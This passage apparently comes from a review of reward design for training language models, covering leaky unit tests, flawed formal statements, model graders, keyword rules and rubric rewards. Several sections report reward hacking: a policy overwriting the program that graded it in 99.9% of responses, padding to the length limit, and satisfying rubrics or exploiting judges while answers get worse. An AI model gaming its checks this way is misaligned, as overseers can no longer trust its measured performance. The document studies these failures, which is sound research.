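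Training also includes correct programs, and too high a reward for counterexamples leads the policy to call these buggy as well. With a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Starting with a high ratio and reducing it once the policy had become more skilled worked better. On the harder logic problems, three runs trained this way were still at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while policies trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

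The researchers had hidden tests that could have checked the "correct" verdicts, but they deliberately didn't use them for these rewards. The threshold also applies to a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and dividing by it would change the threshold.

### Software tests

Unit tests check a program on particular inputs, so they mostly err by passing incorrect programs. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of these problems, using either the original tests or only the tests added in MBPP+ as the reward. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and kept everything else the same.

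The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the policy trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, and according to the analysis, a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely. Zhang examined all 2,821 responses that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were definitely wrong, and many of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests.

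The same wrong program passes every time, so a policy could learn to exploit these errors, but this one didn't. False positives were about as common at the end of training as at the start. One likely reason is that each gap in the tests belongs to one problem and needs its own wrong program, whereas a word such as "Certainly" works on every prompt. Longer training or a stronger model could change the result. A developer can find most of the gaps before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model, and the problems on which the two sets of tests disagreed were largely those where training later rewarded failing code (a rank correlation of 0.80).

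Tests for larger pieces of software have gaps as well. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software projects, and tests check each repair. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, an attacker allowed several attempts found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Zhang notes that the same audit found inflated pass rates on such tasks across 134 public submissions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark for evaluating models, so these errors distort published results but don't by themselves show that training went wrong. If a developer used the tests as a reward, though, training would reward the policy for exploiting the gaps.

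Adding tests to catch wrong solutions can make a verifier reject correct ones. When the auditors had a language model write tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference repair. More tests also can't help if the policy can change them. Gupta and Joshi ran an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. One model eventually did this or tried similar tricks in 99.9% of its responses, and it solved 1.2% of the problems.

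Even a complete and protected set of tests covers only what the program does when it runs. Before accepting a change, the software's maintainers also consider whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

### What "verified" guarantees

Formal proofs have the strictest verifiers. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But someone has to translate the original problem into the formal statement that Lean checks the proof against, and the translation can be wrong. Suppose it accidentally contains the condition "for every whole number n that is greater than itself". No such number exists, so whatever comes next is true and easy to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs that reported 4,833 issues, including empty statements of this kind and others that no one could prove.

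Lean correctly accepts such a proof, but the mathematical problem remains unsolved. "Verified" means only that the response passed this check. Whether the response is also correct depends on what the check covers and how often the check errs on the current policy's responses.

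## What can replace a verifier on open-ended tasks?

There are two kinds of open-ended task. Some have one correct answer that people can word in many ways, such as explaining why a price rose. Others, such as writing a poem, have no correct answer. A rule that compares text fails on both kinds. A better way to compare answers is enough for the first kind, but the second needs a different measure of quality.

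### Why some tasks resist rules

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the first problem arises in exam questions. Rules could check the 60.3% of mathematical questions whose answer was a single number, but only 45.4% of questions across several subjects. Many of the remaining questions ask for a formula, a list or an explanation, so they aren't necessarily matters of opinion. A rule that parses formulas could check some of them, so these figures understate what careful rules can do.

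Tasks without a correct answer are harder to score. Two good poems about a goldfish may have hardly a word in common. Advice to a patient can be strong on one quality, such as accuracy, and weak on another, such as completeness or tone, so someone has to decide how much each quality counts.

Competent judges also disagree. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks reviewers gave the same work were 23.9 raw points apart on average. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rating emotional-support responses agreed well on how soothing a response was (a kappa of 0.80), less well on reframing (0.69) and poorly on endorsement (0.40). No reward can match all the experts when they disagree this much, so it has to follow one expert, an average or a written standard.

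Researchers have tried several substitutes for a rule. These differ in what produces the number during training and in what the number means:

| Substitute | What produces the reward | Meaning of a reward of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with a reference answer | A language model | The grader gives a 70% probability that the answers match |
| Rules drawn from a reference text | Ordinary code | Keyword overlap and style checks average 0.7 |
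| Small scorer trained on ratings | A small neural network | The predicted rating is 3.8 out of 5 |
| Rubric, one verdict per criterion | A language model, then a weighted sum | The criteria judged as met carry 70% of the weight |
| Rubric, one overall rating | A language model | The rating is about 7 out of 10 |

### Comparing a response with a reference answer

Suppose the reference answer is "The price rises because supply falls." The response "Less supply pushes the price up" is correct, but it fails a rule that looks for the reference text. Giving partial credit for shared words doesn't help. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The correct response scores 3/9, or 0.33, while "The price falls because supply rises" scores 1, because it is wrong but uses exactly the same words as the reference.

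Su and colleagues used a language model as the grader instead. It reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, then gives a one-word verdict on whether the answers match. The simplest reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might output, so a second version uses the probability of a match as the reward. If that probability is 80%, the reward is 0.8.

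To make a grader that takes little compute to run, the researchers first trained a policy using verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter grader on 160,000 responses from that run, along with their verdicts. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the small grader learned to reproduce the large model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

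They then trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on school maths questions and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. The maths references averaged 34 to 54 words, compared with about one word in GSM8K. These are the accuracies from one of the three algorithms they tried:

| Reward | School maths | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Rule: response contains the reference text | 58.5% | 26.3% |
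| Rule: Jaccard similarity | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| 72-billion grader, verdict | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| 7-billion grader, verdict | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| 7-billion grader, probability | 62.9% | 30.0% |

Both graders beat both rules. Using the small grader's probability instead of its verdict made no difference in maths and helped slightly on college subjects, but that advantage disappeared with another algorithm (29.0% and 29.1%).

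More training data widened the gap between the rule and the grader. On college subjects, the policy trained with the rule fell from 26.2% after 20,000 questions to 16.9% after 100,000, while the one trained with the small grader rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. This may be because the rule rewards any response containing the reference text, so a policy could earn more reward by listing several candidate answers.

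The comparison is biased towards the graders, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test responses. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a kappa above 0.86 in both areas), and in the version published in 2026, Su and colleagues report that strong language models also agree closely with human evaluators. But a grader that agrees with other evaluators on ordinary responses can still fail when a policy is trained to satisfy it, as the verifier that accepted a lone "{" did. The probability also needs a separate calibration check before anyone can read 0.8 as an 80% chance that the response is right.

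### Turning a reference text into rules

A longer text has no single answer to match, but a good example can show what a response should contain. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns such examples into code. In its method, RLVRR, a language model lists the key points of a reference response and picks short keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the reference.

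During training, code finds the keywords in the policy's response and compares their order with the reference. For each key point, the score is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}},$$

where a common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists, possibly with others in between. Suppose the reference explains vaccines with the keywords "antigen", "antibodies" and "memory cells":

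| Keywords in the response | Common subsequence | Longer list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigen, antibodies, memory cells | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Antibodies, antigen, memory cells | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Each keyword twice in a row, in the reference order | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

The content reward is the average over all key points. When there are several references, the code takes the best match for each key point. The language model also writes small Python functions that check the style of the response, such as its length and formatting, and assigns each function a weight. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

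RLVRR is a rule-based reward because ordinary code computes it, even though a language model wrote the rules. A developer can see exactly which keywords a response lacks. However, the reward measures how closely a response resembles the reference. "The antigen destroys antibodies and memory cells" is false, but it would get full marks for the key point above, while a good explanation that used different words would get nothing.

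Jiang and colleagues trained two base models on 10,000 prompts with different rewards. These are average results on five tests of conversation and instruction-following:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Rubric graded by a language model | 28.3 | 37.2 |
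| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR also did slightly better than training a model to imitate 100,000 references, which reached 30.5 and 38.5. Language models graded several of the tests, but RLVRR still did better than every other reward on IFEval, which is graded by code. At 3 billion parameters, it scored 37.7 on IFEval, compared with 35.4 for the rubric and 32.8 for the reward model. Each training step took 0.7% longer with RLVRR than with random rewards, and 8.3% longer with the reward model.

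The results depended heavily on the details of the rule. When the researchers rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared, the smaller model wrote very long responses to include more of them, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. Choosing keywords with a standard frequency formula instead of a language model lowered the average to 27.4.

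### A small scorer for long answers

A neural network can learn the comparison with a reference instead. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained PrefBERT, a network with only 150 million parameters, on 19,000 answers that had ratings from 1 to 5. It reads the reference and the response, but not the prompt, and predicts

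$$\frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4}.$$

PrefBERT is a reward model, but its scale comes from ratings, so its scores have a zero point and a unit. For example, a prediction of 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4.

Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of this work, show how several measures handle one prompt. It asks for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save a television series. One response runs to 688 words and argues that the petition makes no sense. The other makes the appeal in 58 words:

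| Measure | 688-word response | 58-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L (shared words in order) | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore (similarity of a network's word vectors) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GRM-llama-3B (trained on preference pairs) | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore give the responses nearly the same scores, and GRM-llama-3B scores the wrong one higher. PrefBERT ranks them correctly, but its scores can be inaccurate even though they map to a rating scale. Its 0.45 corresponds to a rating of 2.8 for a response that a person rated 1.

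Li and colleagues then used each measure as the reward for a policy with 3 billion parameters:

| Reward | GPT-4's average rating | People's average rating | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the last two policies almost equally, but people rated the GRM-llama-3B policy below the untrained model. That policy had learned to write up to the length limit by step 60. The researchers would have missed the problem if GPT-4 had been the only judge.

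The human results are less reliable than they look. Four of the researchers rated responses to 150 prompts, without seeing which model wrote each response. PrefBERT's overall average of 3.36 is also lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.50 to 3.60), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. PrefBERT itself may have a weakness, since training with it raised the share of responses with structured formatting from 29% to 81%. The raters often found such responses easier to read, but a longer run might make the policy overuse formatting.

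### Working through a rubric

A rubric replaces the reference text with a list of criteria for one prompt. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight.

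One of their prompts describes a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 mEq (a unit for dissolved substances). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

Suppose response A calculates the total correctly and recommends giving all of it within four hours. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no calculation. This table shortens the criteria and uses the weights from the paper's experiments:

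| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids the mistake of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
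| **Weighted total** | **5.3** | **2.7** | **2.6** |

Response A gets 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, slightly more than response B's 0.49, even though A recommends five times the reference dose. The points A earns for good working make up for those it loses for the unsafe recommendation. A developer can see this by reading the rubric's rows, but couldn't see it from a reward model's single score. One remedy is to give a response no points unless its dose is safe.

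Dividing by the total weight gives every prompt the same reward range. Gunjal and colleagues write that this makes rewards comparable across prompts, but a reward of 0.5 on an easy rubric can still reflect a worse response than 0.5 on a demanding one.

They also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. It usually did better than the weighted sum, but it is much less transparent, because a rating of 5 doesn't show which criteria the judge thought the response met or how it weighed them.

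### Do rubrics improve training?

In the main experiments, GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen2.5-7B's responses during GRPO training. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training with a judge that had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%.

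A smaller experiment separates the contributions of the reference answer and the rubric. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench result |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
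| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference was only 0.3 points better than the reference alone, so a large part of the benefit came from information about the correct answer rather than from the rubric format.

In another test, the weights did not improve the result. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

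GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench responses, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect its biases as a grader. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of a real gain because that test has fixed answers.

None of these baselines is a reward model trained on preference pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison and reaches the conclusion in its title. Jiang and colleagues' results don't support such a general claim. Their rubric reward, modelled on that of Gunjal and colleagues, was 0.5 points worse than a strong reward model at 3 billion parameters and 0.1 points worse at 7 billion. The rubric did better on IFEval at both sizes, while the reward model did better on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges which response is better. Rubrics may therefore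 suit prompts with explicit requirements better than prompts where overall impression matters most.

### Does a rubric make a reward verifiable?

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, in which code checks a single criterion with a weight of 1. A rubric graded by a neural network isn't verifiable in the same sense. Its criteria are explicit, so a person can dispute them, but the network still decides whether the response meets each one, and someone chose the criteria and their weights.

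In the medical example, the reward depends on how strictly the judge reads the rubric. The full fourth criterion requires the steps leading to 780 mEq "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". Response A never adjusts the dose, so a strict judge would mark the criterion as not met, and A's reward would fall from 0.51 to 0.38.

Such disagreements are common. *Autorubric* (2026) compared how two language models, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged research reports. They agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 paired judgements, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was highest (0.65) for reports from the weakest of three systems and lowest (0.40) for reports from the best, where it fell to 0.31 on the core criteria. Judges may therefore become less reliable as a policy improves and its remaining faults become harder to spot.

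*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels increased agreement among language model judges but not their agreement with people. It also cites a method that improved agreement with human labels on one benchmark by dropping criteria on which judges disagreed. Agreement between judges can therefore help find unclear criteria, but it can't replace a comparison with human verdicts.

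A judge model should be compared with human experts on responses like the ones the policy writes. *BenGER* tested whether language models could stand in for a human reviewer, and a score of 0.5 was needed to pass. When compared with the expert who created each task, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0 on solutions written by language models. A developer who had checked this judge only on human-written solutions would have wrongly trusted it to grade a language model's responses.

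Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists other known biases of such judges, which may favour long responses, responses in a certain position or their own writing. They also struggle to grade problems they can't solve. Wolfe argues that detailed rubrics make the judge more reliable and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Recent experiments show two ways a policy can still hack the reward.

The first is to exploit the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by grading the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. Suppose the training judge marks eight of ten criteria as met, and the stronger judge rejects two of those eight. By the stronger judge's grading, the training judge has wrongly credited two of the ten criteria. If that share grows during training, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger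 judge makes errors too, so the measure can miss weaknesses that both judges share.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty by adding known biases to a judge, which lets them see when the policy starts to exploit one. They also compare biases by how easily a policy discovers and exploits them. This method doesn't show how common reward hacking is with ordinary judges.

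The second way is to satisfy the rubric while neglecting what it leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy on medical prompts with a strong judge. Three frontier models then compared its responses with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

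A better judge can't fix this, because the problem is in the rubric's criteria. A rubric might reward a response for mentioning side effects, dosage and follow-up without penalizing repetition or unsupported claims. A policy that mentions everything would then meet every criterion, but its responses would still be unpleasant or even misleading to read. The comparison without a rubric is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it depends on the same models' general preferences. Still, a gap this large is a good reason for a developer to have people read the responses.

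### Proofs

Proofs fall between maths problems and essays. A proof, unlike a poem, is either valid or not, but we can learn almost nothing about its validity from its last line. If the prompt asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, every response can end with that statement, whether or not its reasoning is valid. A grader that compares only the final line with a reference, like the one Su and colleagues built, would accept them all.

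Suppose a response tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing both as 2k + 1 and adding them to get 4k + 2. The algebra is correct, but because both numbers use the same k, the proof covers only an odd number added to itself. A valid proof needs only a different choice of letters near the beginning, writing the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, which add up to 2(a + b + 1).

A formal checker such as Lean would catch this mistake, but only after someone had correctly translated the statement and the proof into its language. A developer needs a person or a model to judge the steps of a proof written in ordinary language.

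For a proof about two odd numbers, a rubric can list the steps that matter, such as "uses different letters for the two numbers". It can also penalise faulty reasoning in problems with a numerical answer, where a rule would reward a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes such work in maths and concludes that rubrics complement verifiable rewards. But a criterion written for one proof may reject another valid one, such as a proof that uses no letters and instead notes that each odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2.

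*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the judge name the step each criterion applies to. Two of the researchers checked 664 of the judge's verdicts by hand. They agreed with the judge on whether the response met the criterion in 89.3% of cases (a kappa of 0.76). Where both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. This is better than the two judges did in *Autorubric*, though the tasks differ. The judge is still far less reliable than a formal checker, and one wrong verdict about a crucial step is enough to reward an invalid proof.

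### Dividing tasks among rewards

A developer doesn't have to choose one reward for everything. DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning and, only briefly at the end, reward models for general requests. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar division on a model with 3 billion parameters, always with 10,000 training prompts:

| Training prompts and rewards | Maths tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
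| All maths, rule | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| All open-ended, RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half maths with a rule, half open-ended with RLVRR | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Half maths with a rule, half open-ended with a reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The mixture with RLVRR matched the all-maths run on maths and came close to the all-open-ended run on the other tests. Using the reward model instead gave worse results on both, but it still did much better on open-ended tests than training on maths alone, so in this experiment a preference score was useful for conversation and writing, though not the best choice. Jiang and most of the team work at Huawei, and several of the researchers behind *Crossing the Reward Bridge* work at Tencent. The rewards tested in their papers may not be the ones their companies use in products.

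In agent work, preferences can rank attempts that a rule can't tell apart. A software agent may take dozens of steps to search a project, edit files and run tests, and then earn a 0 because one test fails. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tests as the main reward but has the policy compare its own attempts at the same task. The policy compares only attempts with the same test result, so it never decides whether an attempt passed. For failed attempts, it can see the correct repair when judging which one made more progress.

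A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into scores for the attempts, and another formula limits the scores to a small range. In the main experiments, failed attempts get between −0.15 and 0.15, and successful ones always get 1. Like HERO, the method therefore never ranks a failed attempt above a successful one, but it needs no separate reward model.

When every attempt fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the effect of this small range, as it does with HERO. Wu and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts the other attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward, without dividing. If four failed attempts get 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15, the best one's advantage is only 0.20.

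On SWE-bench Verified, the comparisons raised the average success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7%, and of a 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random extra rewards of the same size didn't produce these gains. Accuracy also rose in every setting on a second set of repair tasks, SWE-bench-Live Lite, though by less than 2 points each time. The reported margins of error come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.
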